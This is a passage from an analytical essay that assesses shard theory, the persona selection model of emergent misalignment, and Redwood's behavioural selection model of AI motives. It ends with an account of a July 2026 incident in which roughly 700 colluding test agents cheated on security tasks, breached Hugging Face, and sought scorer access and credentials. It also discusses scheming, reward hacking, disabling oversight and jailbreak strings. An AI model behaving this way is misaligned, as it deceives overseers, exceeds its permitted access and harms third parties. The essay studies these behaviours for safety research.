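Turner's first idea was to subtract the cheese's effect from the network's activations. To measure that effect, the team ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese and took the difference between the two sets of activations. When they subtracted this "cheese vector" at every step, the mouse mostly ignored the cheese and headed for the top-right region. Adding random numbers of similar size made its behaviour incoherent, so general disruption did not explain the result.

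A cheese vector from one maze usually had no effect in another unless the cheese was in about the same place. This suggests that subtracting the vector mostly stopped the network from registering cheese at that location, rather than removing a general tendency to seek cheese.

Mini and colleagues also found 11 channels whose high values followed the cheese around the maze. To check what these channels did, they replaced the channels' values with values from a different maze. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the decision square in 11 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40 per cent when it was in a different place. The channels therefore affected behaviour mainly, but not only, through the information they carried about the cheese's location.

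Setting a single activation in one of these channels to a high value often drew the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze. This worked best near the usual route to the top right. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the actual cheese worked better still, so the network must have had cheese-related circuits that the team had not found.

A reader asked why these channels should count as part of a motivation to seek cheese, when they might only represent a belief about where the cheese is. Turner replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for whatever computation draws the mouse to a target that follows the cheese, including the representation of its location. That definition is reasonable, but it makes the edits weak evidence for shards. An agent whose only goal was cheese would also go to the wrong place if someone changed its belief about the cheese's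 location. A better test would change how strongly the mouse seeks cheese without changing its information about where the cheese is.

### Forecasts compared with findings

The table gives the range of probabilities from readers who answered each question. Only one reader answered the two questions about distance.

| Forecast | Readers' probability | What the team found |
|---|---|---|
| The network has a single objective that it plans over | 0.5–80% | No |
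| It has several context-dependent goals | 15–60% | Yes, in the team's judgement |
| It combines a part that roughly seeks cheese with one that roughly seeks the corner | 60–85% | Roughly, but its goals are "richer" than these two |
| Cheese near the corner makes success more likely | 90% | Yes, the strongest effect |
| Cheese near the fork in a straight line makes success more likely | 70% | Probably, but the evidence was inconsistent |
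| Editing at most 0.01% of activations can send the mouse to a range of places in 75% of mazes | 1–40% | One activation often worked, but unreliably far from the usual route |

The team had expected to find a cheese goal and a corner goal, and at first dismissed cases that fitted neither as exceptions. It later called this a mistake. That admission makes the second row harder to score, because readers could choose between one goal, several goals and "something weirder". One reader gave "something weirder" a probability of 99 per cent and could reasonably claim to have been right.

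The third row shows that a correct prediction can be weak evidence for a theory. If we count the result as a yes, a shard theorist who was certain of it would gain a likelihood ratio of at most 1/0.6, or about 1.7 to 1, over the least confident reader. The readers didn't need shard theory to make these forecasts. The one who gave 90 per cent for cheese near the corner reasoned that the network had probably learned to go up and to the right as a first heuristic. The shortcut view suggests much the same, since the corner was correlated with the cheese in training.

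The mouse's behaviour was harder to explain by a single goal. It sometimes walked away from cheese three squares away, which it would not do if it had only learned to seek cheese, and it made detours, which it would not do if it had only learned to go to the corner. Turner says the results refute extremely confident versions of the view that reinforcement learning selects goals for how well they maximise reward in training, because going to the corner would often have missed the cheese even in training. Another reader doubted that anyone held such an extreme view.

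### One imperfect goal

A more complex single-goal account, which the team itself described, fits much better. Suppose the mouse gains some value at each step from being near the corner, gains a fixed bonus for reaching the cheese, and prefers to have both sooner. Suppose also that it plans as if the game continues after it reaches the cheese. This mouse would be more likely to go for cheese that was few steps away or close to the corner, because it would lose less value by making the detour. Both effects were still supported after the team's later checks. The effect of the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese would be hard for this account to explain, but it has the weakest support.

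The team doubted that such an account would predict behaviour in detail, but agreed that it should be tested fairly. One could also say that an agent that values both cheese and the corner already has two goals. The disagreement would then be about whether the relative importance of these goals is fixed or changes as the mouse moves. Data from one fork per maze cannot settle this, so researchers would need to follow the mouse through a whole maze and look for reversals that no fixed set of values could explain.

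Alternatively, the mouse may have one goal and be bad at pursuing it. The 11 channels registered cheese in parts of the maze where it had never appeared during training, so the network did not simply fail to detect it. But later layers may never have learned to find a route to those parts. The mouse would then fall back on its usual path to the corner, and the distances would predict its choices in much the same way.

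Several results would have counted against shard theory. The mouse might have gone for the cheese in every maze, or for the corner in every maze. The maze's layout might not have helped predict its choices. Or the mouse might have been most attracted to cheese far from the corner, in contexts least like those where it had been rewarded. None of these happened, so the theory passed a test, but many people with no commitment to it would have expected it to pass.

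A critic who thought the network was too weak to show the behaviour of capable agents proposed a more demanding test. He offered even odds that DreamerV3, a more powerful learning algorithm, would produce a mouse that reached the cheese in more than 90 per cent of test mazes. Turner said he would be somewhat surprised by a figure above 90 per cent and very surprised by one above 99. He also noted that a network with a quarter as many channels per layer had learned the training task equally well, which makes it less likely that the original was too small. But he thought the result would matter little for shard theory as applied to language models, so even a clear failure would not have refuted much of the theory.

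### What remained unconfirmed

Turner later said he had stopped writing about shard theory partly because he had not confirmed even some basic suspicions, such as that real systems develop several situational shards. He regards the maze results as evidence that they do. Some people had told him that the theory merely restated the common view of networks as collections of heuristics. He replied that shards are supposed to interlock and gradually build up intelligence, including the ability to plan. The maze experiment did not test this claim. In 2023 the team said it did not yet understand in any depth how the rest of the network used the cheese channels.

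The cheese vector had more influence on later research than the theory did. Early in the project, after seeing it work in a few mazes, Turner estimated a 60 per cent chance that the same technique could quickly remove or change a language model's values without retraining. Researchers soon applied the technique to language models, beginning with GPT-2-XL in 2023, and Turner has claimed credit for foreseeing how important such methods would become. Their success is evidence that developers can steer a model by editing its activations, but not that the model has shards, since a model with one goal might be just as easy to steer.

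Turner has also said that thinking of GPT-4 as having shards predicts its behaviour well, and better than thinking of it as pursuing a fixed objective. This is harder to check than his claims about the mouse. The mouse was rewarded only for finding the cheese, and the researchers knew where that had happened. A language model learns mostly from predicting text, so a list of its rewards would cover only a small part of its training. To make a comparable forecast, a shard theorist would first have to specify what in the rest of its training corresponds to finding the cheese.

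## The persona selection model

The persona selection model starts from text prediction, the part of a language model's training that shard theory does not cover well. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model learns from text to imitate many characters, and that later training mostly determines which of them it plays. They published the idea on a blog of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and do not claim it is original, since others had discussed similar ideas from 2022 onwards. "The persona theory" is a clearer name for it, because the networks it describes are also called models.

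### The theory and its rule for predictions

A network that predicts text has to predict what people in the text will say and do. To continue a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, the network needs some representation of what both of them want. Marks and colleagues call the characters a network learns to imitate this way "personas".

Developers then train the network on dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant. According to the theory, the network starts this stage with many hypotheses about what the Assistant is like, such as helpful, rude or manipulative. Each training example consists of a prompt x and an answer y. It raises the weight of the hypotheses under which y was a likely answer to x, and lowers the weight of the others. For any two characters A and B,

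odds of A over B afterwards = odds before × P(y | x, A) / P(y | x, B)

where P(y | x, A) is the probability that character A would answer x with y. This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence. Marks and colleagues state the idea in words and say only that training "can be viewed as" such an update.

To derive a prediction, one asks what sort of character would give the trained answer to the prompt, and expects training to make the Assistant more like that character. This rule is more explicit than any that shard theory had, but whoever applies it still has to decide which characters to consider and how likely each one is to give that answer.

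### Insecure code

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws the user had not asked for, then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of questions, about 20 per cent of the answers were misaligned, for example expressing a wish to harm people or take over the world. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers.

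*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on this work, notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming. Two control datasets, one of secure code and one of insecure code with an educational purpose, did not produce the effect.

In one training example, a user building a health app supplies a program with a gap in it. The answer fills the gap with a function whose documentation warns in a red box against using it on data from untrusted sources. Marks and colleagues suggest that someone who does this unasked may be malicious, enjoy sabotaging users, or be generally sarcastic. Such people would also give harmful or alarming answers to other questions, so the rule predicts emergent misalignment.

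To see what the prediction depends on, suppose (with invented numbers) that a well-meaning expert would insert such a flaw in 1 per cent of answers, a careless programmer in 20 per cent, and a malicious one in 60 per cent.

| Character | Before training | After one example | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-meaning expert | 98% | 62% | 4% | 0.1% |
| Careless programmer | 1.5% | 19% | 24% | 10% |
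| Malicious programmer | 0.5% | 19% | 72% | 90% |

Suppose instead that careless programmers insert such flaws 60 per cent of the time and malicious ones, who prefer subtler methods, 50 per cent. The odds of a careless programmer over a malicious one start at 3 to 1 and grow by a factor of 1.2 with each example. After 20 examples they exceed 100 to 1, and the rule predicts a sloppy but harmless Assistant.

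A reader of the post made a similar objection. Most insecure code comes from people who never learned to write it securely, so if fine-tuning on it had left the model harmless, supporters could have said the theory predicted this. One of the authors replied that the flaws in the dataset do not look like ordinary carelessness. The reader disagreed, saying that some are common mistakes, and that people sometimes even use the command that gives every user of a computer full access to a file to get rid of error messages. The author then estimated that about one-sixth of the examples insert this command unasked, and pointed out that the answers fill in only a few lines, which always contain a flaw.

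Thousands of examples would overwhelm almost any starting odds, so the reader's point about how common careless programmers are matters less than it seems. The outcome depends on which character makes the examples more probable, and neither side had measured that. A model that followed Bayes' rule exactly would also be nearly certain of one character long before the 6,000th example, yet most of the fine-tuned model's answers were not misaligned. This does not refute the theory, since a malicious character might behave well most of the time, but it does mean the theory does not predict how often answers will be misaligned.

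### Which character appeared

Later work confirmed that the effect also occurs with training data other than code. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports on three models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data. Each model answered 168 prompts from outside its training domain, eight times per prompt. The misalignment rates were 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 per cent.

Such rates depend on what the scoring method counts. According to *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, a small model fine-tuned on several harmless, real-life datasets also showed emergent misalignment by the usual method. The researchers read the answers and found that the method had counted several types of response that were not really emergent misalignment. The usual rates may therefore be too high, and comparing them with the rate for a model fine-tuned on harmless data is more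 informative than reporting them alone.

Researchers also disagree about what kind of character the fine-tuning brings out. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, describe it as a broadly coherent "evil" persona. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* disputes this. In one of its tests, the original GPT-4o judged whether answers came from a person or a language model, and rated the insecure-code model's answers as far more likely to be human. On this reading, fine-tuning removed the Assistant's restraint and left something like an ordinary person talking freely.

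The title of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* suggests a related view, that narrow fine-tuning erodes earlier safety training. Fine-tuning in general cannot be the cause, since fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect. But insecure code might erode safety training more than secure code does, without implying any character. The persona theory can accommodate an unfiltered person as easily as an evil one, because both are characters. Testing the theory here therefore requires specifying beforehand which of the two the examples imply, and how the two characters' answers would differ.

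### Archaic bird names

In a later experiment that is easier to judge, Betley's group trained a language model to use archaic names for birds. The model then answered other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, saying, for example, that the United States has 38 states. People who use such names are far more likely to have lived in the 19th century than people who do not, so the rule predicts that the Assistant will become more like a person of that time.

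The opposite conclusion is harder to argue for with this derivation. The reader who objected to the insecure-code example conceded that a null result here would be hard to explain away. One would have to suppose that many people on the internet use outdated bird names for fun.

The experiment could also be made quantitative. The United States had 38 states only from 1876 to 1889. If training makes the Assistant more like a person of a particular period, then training on names current in the 1830s should lead to answers of about 25 states, and names from the 1890s to answers of about 45. If the model had merely learned to sound old-fashioned, we would not expect its answers to match the period of the names.

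### Insecure code on request

The same answer can imply a different character if the prompt changes. If an assistant writes insecure code because the user asked for it, it is following instructions, so the rule predicts that training on such examples will not make it malicious. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act but not to bully. The educational control in the original experiment had already given the predicted result.

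In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) turned the idea into a general method. They added an instruction requesting the unwanted trait to the training examples, then removed the instruction for the test. In a simple demonstration, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on Spanish maths answers written in capital letters, and the model then used both Spanish and capitals in unrelated conversations. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the fine-tuned model answered unrelated questions in English but still often used capitals.

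Tan and colleagues used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to reduce emergent misalignment. It greatly reduced misalignment from insecure code and two other datasets. They also compared four instructions on the insecure code alone.

| Instruction added during training | Reduced misalignment |
|---|---|
| The assistant is malicious and evil | Yes |
| The assistant's code often contains a subtle error, but it is otherwise helpful | Yes |
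| Nearly the same wording, without the subtle error | No |
| A meaningless string | No |

The third row shows that adding just any text about coding would not have worked. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues changed what an instruction meant to a small model while keeping its wording the same. They taught the model to use capitals when told "You are Alice" and Spanish when told "You are Bob". Instructions that depended on these associations worked as inoculation after that training but not before it. This was a severe test of the claim that inoculation depends on what the instruction implies about the Assistant.

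Tan and colleagues offer an alternative to the persona theory's explanation of these results. They suggest that the instruction makes the training answers less surprising, so gradient descent puts less pressure on the model to change as a whole. The two explanations agree when every plausible character would give the answer with a probability near 1, because the answer is then unsurprising and is also no evidence of which character gave it. They differ when the answer is equally unlikely from every character, as with a random string of digits. If surprise determines how much the model changes, training on such answers should change it broadly, whereas the persona theory predicts no change in the Assistant's character.

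One result fits the theory badly. The models that Tan and colleagues trained with the "evil" instruction no longer gave broadly misaligned answers, but they still wrote insecure code when the instruction was absent. If the instruction had fully accounted for the insecure code, the ordinary Assistant should not have written it. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction targeted the broad misalignment and not the narrow habit of writing insecure code. Telling these models at test time that they write insecure code could also bring back broad misalignment, a result Tan and colleagues describe as mysterious.

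### Predictions and accommodations

Researchers discovered emergent misalignment by accident, and it surprised them. Edward Turner (not the Turner of shard theory), Anna Soligo and colleagues, who have since studied the effect, report that experts surveyed before its publication found the result highly unexpected. If somebody had used the persona theory to predict the result, that would have been strong evidence for the theory, because the likelihood ratio against the surveyed experts would have been large. The theory's main ideas had been public since 2022, but Marks and colleagues use it to explain the result and don't claim to have predicted it.

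The result may still count as evidence for the theory. The early versions cannot have relied on it, so it is novel for them by the definition of novelty that most philosophers now use. But one of the authors has said that emergent misalignment helped persuade him of the theory. This is a problem because the rule requires a judgement about which character the examples imply, and people who already know the result are likely to choose a character that fits it.

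Another dataset from Tan and colleagues shows how hard that judgement can be. It pairs questions about art, music and literature with answers that express very unusual tastes, such as a liking for solos on an out-of-tune recorder. The answers were harmless, but GPT-4.1 became more misaligned after training on them. Training on answers that expressed popular tastes had no such effect. In hindsight, it is easy to explain this by saying that people who claim to love out-of-tune recorders are often trolls, but someone who applied the rule beforehand might equally have predicted an eccentric but kind Assistant.

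Tan and colleagues propose that the model nonetheless "perceives" malign intent in the data. The "evil" instruction reduced the effect here too, which gives their explanation some support. If the model did not associate odd tastes with malice, the instruction should have worked no better than the meaningless string.

Researchers could remove most of the guesswork by measuring how the training answers relate to different personas before any fine-tuning. They could describe a malicious assistant in one prompt and a harmless eccentric in another, then record the probability that the original model assigns to each training answer after each prompt. The theory would predict that training moves the Assistant towards whichever description makes the answers more probable. Anyone could derive this prediction, and an experiment could show it to be wrong. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026)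 finds that the rates at which a fine-tuned persona appears inside and outside the training domain are often consistently related, so some regularity does seem to exist.

### Mistakes blamed on limited capability

Marks and colleagues discuss three kinds of behaviour that seem to contradict the theory because no human or fictional character would be likely to behave that way.

- Models that are good at mathematics sometimes state that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, or miscount the letter *r* in "strawberry".
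- When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 concluded in its written reasoning that this was correct. It then answered that it was incorrect, reversed itself and apologised.
- Certain nonsense strings, which researchers found by an automated search, make models comply with harmful requests that they would otherwise refuse.

Their explanation is that the network is imitating the Assistant, but badly. They compare it to an author whose character says that water boils at 50°C. Perhaps the author wanted the character to be wrong, or didn't know any better. Both are consistent with the author simply writing a character. Only a third kind of explanation, such as the author using the number to send a coded message, would correspond to a failure of the theory.

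This is an auxiliary assumption, and we can test it for the first kind of mistake. If the network cannot compare 9.11 with 9.9, it should also fail when continuing a page of a mathematics textbook, where no Assistant is speaking. If it succeeds there but fails as the Assistant, lack of ability does not explain the mistake. The assumption also implies that such mistakes should become rarer as models become more capable.

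This explanation does not fit the second case, since the model had just written the right answer. Marks and colleagues guess instead that the network may represent the Assistant both as knowledgeable and as someone who says "no" to very easy yes-or-no questions, perhaps because they look like trick questions. This can also be tested, since the wrong "no" should be less common when the question is clearly not a trick, for instance in a list of sums from a child's homework.

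Marks and colleagues point out that the nonsense strings were found by searching for text that makes an answer open with a phrase like "Sure, here's". Once an answer has begun that way, the most likely character is one who complies. This second step has independent support, because people can often get harmful answers by writing such an opening themselves. Marks and colleagues attribute the first step, from the string to the opening, to a bug in the network. Another reader proposed that the string might instead lead the network to have the Assistant give in to a wish to please. The behaviour would then be in character, so the theory could accommodate it under either explanation.

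These explanations are individually reasonable, but Marks and colleagues allow several others. They say that the theory may not be a complete account, that the Assistant need not be one consistent character, and that a model can drop out of character entirely. A defender could therefore attribute an inconsistent answer to a mixture of personas, an answer unlike any persona to a lapse in character, and a bizarre answer to limited capability. Marks and colleagues list as an open question which kinds of learning the theory rules out. Until someone answers it, the assumption about capability protects the theory from any single odd result, though not from a test showing that the assumption is false.

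### Persona features inside the network

Evidence from inside the network depends less on judging how a character would behave. Wang and colleagues examined versions of GPT-4o with emergent misalignment, using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature, which they named "toxic persona", controlled the misalignment more strongly than any other. They could increase or suppress misaligned behaviour by turning this feature up or down. It was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in the kind of text used for pretraining.

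The result supports the claim that fine-tuning reuses something the network had learned from text, since fine-tuning might instead have created a new feature or mainly strengthened one for faulty code. It is weaker evidence that the network had learned a character, because villains' speeches also have harmful content, and the feature might respond to that. A good test would be to measure how active the feature is on a dry manual for making poison, which has no villain, and on a kindly doctor's description of the same poison.

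Chen and colleagues found directions in a model's activations, which they call persona vectors, for traits including evil, flattery and a tendency to make things up. Prompts and fine-tuning can both shift the activations along the same direction. Marks and colleagues take this as a sign that fine-tuning works much as a prompt does, by changing which character the model is most likely to play.

They also warn that the evidence may be skewed, because features learned during pretraining may be easier for researchers to interpret than features learned later. If so, researchers will mostly find reused features. Studies that compare networks before and after the later training find some new features. In one study, under 1 per cent of features were new, but that share does not measure how much influence they have. Many of the new features concern behaviour specific to assistants, such as refusing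 a request or responding to questions about the model's emotions.

### Whether the general solution is just easier

Edward Turner, Soligo and colleagues explain emergent misalignment without relying on characters. A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice could fit the data with a narrow rule, "give bad advice about medicine", or with a general one, "give harmful answers". Ordinary training did not find the narrow rule, but they could teach it by penalising the model for changing its answers on other topics. The general rule fitted the data with a smaller change to the weights and was less sensitive to small disturbances of them. On this account, training reaches the general rule because it is easier to learn. This is a form of the simplicity view in which the pretrained network determines what is simple.

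Both explanations predict emergent misalignment and can explain why several narrow datasets have similar effects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* measured how much fine-tuning raised the probability of fixed misaligned answers relative to harmless ones. On ten validation pairs, the average shift was almost the same for the medical, financial and sports models (0.290, 0.296 and 0.290). All the misaligned answers came from the medical model, but even without that limitation, the similarity would fit one shared "evil" persona and one easy general solution equally well.

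The two explanations give different predictions when only a character connects the training examples to the later behaviour. Betley's group tested such a case with the *Terminator* films. In the first film, set in 1984, the Terminator is a killer, and in the second it protects people. The researchers fine-tuned a language model to answer like the good Terminator. When they told it that the year was 1984, it behaved like the evil one.

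A general solution to benevolent training examples would be to behave benevolently, so the rival theory gives no reason to expect malice in 1984. The persona theory does give a reason, because the examples imply a particular character, and the network has learned from text that this character was malicious in that year. Of the experiments here, this one most clearly favours the persona theory over its rival.

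A defender of the general-solution account could reply that "be the Terminator" is itself an easy solution. That may be right, but then what is easy to learn depends on the characters the network already knows. Marks and colleagues make much the same point in support of the persona selection model when they argue that training tends to reuse personas because that is easier than learning new behaviour from scratch. The remaining disagreement is about cases like insecure code, where learning to be harmful in general and adopting a malicious character would lead to the same answers. The Terminator experiment shows that characters can guide generalisation, but not that they did so in those cases.

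The unusual tastes are a less clear-cut example. Malice is not a more general version of liking out-of-tune recorders, so the general-solution account would not obviously have predicted the misalignment. The persona theory could explain it, but only by assuming an association that nobody had measured.

### An easy test

A month after Marks and colleagues published the theory, Keeman (March 2026) derived two predictions from it in *Whether, Not Which* and reported that both had come true. The first was that language models should already represent emotions after pretraining, before anyone trains them as assistants. The second was that methods from clinical psychology should be useful for studying them.

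Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote 96 short scenes that suggest an emotion without naming it. One describes a table set for two, with an untouched plate and an urn. He ran these scenes and 96 neutral texts through three pretrained models and their assistant versions. He trained simple classifiers to predict the emotion from each network's activations. He scored them by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

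| Task, for Llama-3-8B | Pretrained only | Assistant version |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional or neutral | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Which of eight emotions | 0.988 | 0.981 |

The results for the other two models were similar. They confirm the first prediction, but this was not a severe test. A network that predicts stories well has to distinguish grief from rage, because grieving and enraged characters will say and do different things next. Almost any account of language models would predict this result, including the view that the Assistant is a mask worn by something with alien goals. If the persona theory gave the result a probability of 0.98 and its rival gave it 0.95, the likelihood ratio would be only about 1.03 to 1. The experiment also concerns emotions in text the network reads, whereas the theory is about the character that answers.

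The second prediction is too vague to fail easily. Removing the emotion words was a good way to rule out a classifier that only detects them, but this is an ordinary experimental control that would have been just as useful if the persona theory were false.

Comparing how the networks arrange the emotions was more informative. In Llama-3-8B, assistant training made texts with the same emotion cluster more closely, raising a standard clustering score from 0.044 to 0.091. In Gemma-2-9B, the score fell from 0.089 to 0.038 after assistant training. Keeman suggests that the effect may differ between model families. The persona theory made no prediction about the direction of the change, so the disagreement is not evidence for or against it.

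### Behaviour outside the Assistant's part

Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant's character explains everything a model does. The theory would be more useful if it did, but one of their own experiments gives a reason for doubt. They wrote a message in which a user offers Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss. Heads meant a harmless probability problem, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The message broke off just before the result. The model continued it with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. The pretrained version typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

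The Assistant's preferences had affected text that was supposed to come from the user. The network as a whole may have acquired those preferences, it may now predict stories in which events turn out as the Assistant prefers, or the Assistant's traits may have spread to other characters. Marks and colleagues do not think the result does much to show which explanation is right.

*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the theory's explanations of insecure code and bird names, but considers it incomplete for models that reason at length before answering. Such a model may propose an answer, write "wait", propose another, and finally pick the best. The essay argues that little of this procedure depends on a persona, though a persona can influence which answers the model proposes and which it picks. For example, a friendly robot that wants coffee will reject a plan that involves kicking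 a baby out of the way.

Developers increasingly train this kind of reasoning by rewarding correct solutions to problems in mathematics and programming. Asking what sort of character would solve a hard equation gives almost no guidance, because any sort might. The rule is therefore least informative about a fast-growing part of training, and other outcomes, such as a model that seeks reward for its own sake, need separate arguments. Marks and colleagues say they did not notice the theory becoming a worse guide during 2025, when this later training expanded a great deal, but they describe this as an intuitive impression. To test it, they would need to record forecasts for successive models and compare how often those forecasts come true.

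## Theories of AI motives that agree on training behaviour

When developers reward a language model for solving problems, different motives can lead it to the same solutions. The model might want reward for its own sake. It might want its developers to release it so that it can carry out a plan of its own. Or it might have picked up many narrow habits that happen to earn reward. Developers cannot tell which of these is true by watching the model solve training problems, although each could lead to very different behaviour later.

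### The behavioural selection model

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed a framework for this problem, the behavioural selection model, in December 2025. It treats training as selection among "cognitive patterns", which are any computations inside a network that influence what the network does. Training strengthens the patterns that cause well-rewarded behaviour, so these are the most likely to influence the network in deployment, when people use it for real work.

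Mallen and Shlegeris draw this as a causal graph, with arrows from causes to effects. For a coding task, a simplified version would be:

action → tests pass → reward → pattern strengthened → influence in deployment → long-term power

A pattern can aim at any point along this chain. As long as each step reliably leads to the next, patterns with different aims will choose the same action. The model describes three main families of motive that can do as well as possible in training:

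- Fitness-seekers want to be selected, or want something that comes just before selection, such as reward.
- Schemers want something that comes after selection, such as long-term power, and seek reward only as a means to it.
- Kludges are mixtures of local drives, much like shards, towards things that come before reward, such as passing tests or flattering the user.

Suppose a coding model can pass a badly written test by copying in the expected answer instead of solving the problem. If cheating earns the most reward, all three kinds of model will cheat, and their behaviour will differ only when the situation changes.

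| Motive | Badly written test in training | In deployment, a chance to set its own reward to the maximum | In deployment, a chance to disable human oversight for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | Cheats | Takes it | Takes it if this raises its reward |
| Scheming | Cheats | Takes it only if this serves its plan | Takes it if it expects to succeed |
| Kludge | Cheats | No clear prediction | Probably ignores it, if training never rewarded anything similar |

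Which family emerges depends on inductive bias. *Fitness-Seekers*, from Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where Shlegeris works, argues that fitness-seekers and schemers are both simple in that each has a single goal that applies everywhere. But a schemer also needs reasoning such as "seek reward only while this helps my long-term goal". Training never uses the condition for stopping, so it might wither away and leave a fitness-seeker. Like the counting argument for scheming, this argument depends on how one measures simplicity. The claim about withering is easier to test. Researchers could teach a small model a rule with an exception, train it further on cases where the exception never applies, and check whether the exception survives.

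Fitness-seekers can also differ from each other. In reinforcement learning, what strengthens an action at time t is often its return:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at time t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. Suppose γ is 0.5 and a model can have a reward of 4 now or 6 at the next step. A model that wants the most reward in total will wait for the 6. A model that wants the highest return for its current action will take the 4, because the later reward is worth only 0.5 × 6 = 3. Language models usually get a single reward at the end of a task, in which case the two motives lead to the same choices. Redwood Research thinks the second kind of model might be safer, since it would be very hard to seize power with a single action.

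### What the model leaves out

One of the model's authors later clarified that it omits some very important influences, above all reflection. An AI system that thinks about its own goals might change them, and this could be the main cause of its motives. The clarification also compares AI systems with people, whose motives owe much to culture as well as natural selection. Systems that communicate and remember might develop something like culture during deployment.

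These omissions are reasonable. But as with the merging of shards, a defender of the model could blame any failed prediction on reflection, unless someone had specified in advance which systems reflect too much for the model to apply.

Motives outside the three families are also possible. *What goals will AIs have?* considers a hypothetical system that can automate AI research. It might follow its written instructions, its developers' real intentions, or a distorted version of either. For example, the instructions might tell it to act in humanity's best interests, while nearly all its training rewards it for helping one company with research. Wondering whether the research is good for humanity would take time away from earning reward, so training would favour a system that believes it is.

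The main argument for reward-seeking is that training will modify any other goal that conflicts with reward. The essay replies that such conflicts may be rare or absent in training, and that few people are obsessed with their own brain's reward system. It also allows that a system might compromise by balancing several goals or pursuing different goals in different contexts. Real systems may well be like this, but it is easy to fit a mixture of goals to behaviour after observing it.

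### Tests that might separate the motives

Redwood Research proposes "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a model full control over its weights and training process inside an isolated container and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A model that cares only about current reward should accept, even if this means its developers never release it. A schemer should decline because it needs to be released. An "influence-seeker", a kind of fitness-seeker that wants influence in deployment more than reward, should also decline.

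The test depends on the model believing the offer, but the model may suspect that the developers will interrupt it and train it to behave differently. Suppose, for illustration, that a reward-seeker would accept 60 per cent of the time and any other model 5 per cent. Acceptance would then favour reward-seeking by 12 to 1. Refusal would count against it by only 0.95/0.4, or about 2.4 to 1, and would not show whether the model was a schemer or simply well behaved. If developers trained models on the results, a reward-seeker might learn to distrust the offer, and the test would stop working.

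Another possible test is to have a model check the work of a copy of itself. A reward-seeker should report the copy's misbehaviour if reports earn reward. A schemer might protect a copy that shares its plans, and an influence-seeker might not report the copy in case doing so got both of them withdrawn. *What goals will AIs have?* suggests situations where a model would actually earn reward for plainly violating its instructions. Such situations would help distinguish reward-seeking from instruction-following, but a schemer might take the reward too.

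Developers can also keep some of their best methods of checking work out of training and use them later to test whether a model cheats. Redwood Research points out that this can reveal cheating without revealing the motive.

### The investigation of OpenAI's agents

An incident in July 2026 gave researchers an unusually large record of what AI agents wrote while misbehaving. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of computer security tasks. Its creators estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs were impossible to break into in the required way. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate, mostly to help each other cheat. Around 700 of them joined an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

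OpenAI let three outside researchers examine about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. Two of the researchers were from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one was from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the intrusion in its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

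| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer, the program that would decide whether an agent had passed, was the main motive for about 60 per cent of the agents. Finding solutions or other agents' records was the main motive for about 30 per cent. These figures correct the earlier account in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, which gave the goal as stealing test solutions. That goal would have looked much the same from outside.

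The agents were also wrong about the scorer. They had found a way to produce correct answers within hours, but believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI had not included such a check, so the agents could have submitted the answers. A simple habit of submitting the right answer as soon as it is available therefore can't explain what they did, which depended on a belief about how somebody would judge them.

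### What each motive would have predicted

| Motive | Prediction for agents with impossible tasks | What the investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the agent's own task | Strong interest in the scorer, and no sacrifices for others | Strong interest, but some agents risked or ended their own runs to help others |
| Influence in deployment | No misconduct that might stop the model's release, if humans are likely to notice it | About 700 agents joined a conspicuous intrusion |
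| Scheming | Careful concealment from humans, and attempts to gain lasting power | Little sign of deceiving humans, but wide interest in infrastructure and credentials |
| Kludge | Behaviour like that rewarded in training, even where it is no use to the agent | Agents freely shared discoveries, but how they were trained is mostly unknown |

The interest in the scorer was the most common finding, but it does little to distinguish the motives, because a reward-seeker and a schemer that wants to look capable both need to pass. If the interest had a probability of 0.97 under reward-seeking and 0.9 under scheming, the likelihood ratio would be only about 1.1 to 1.

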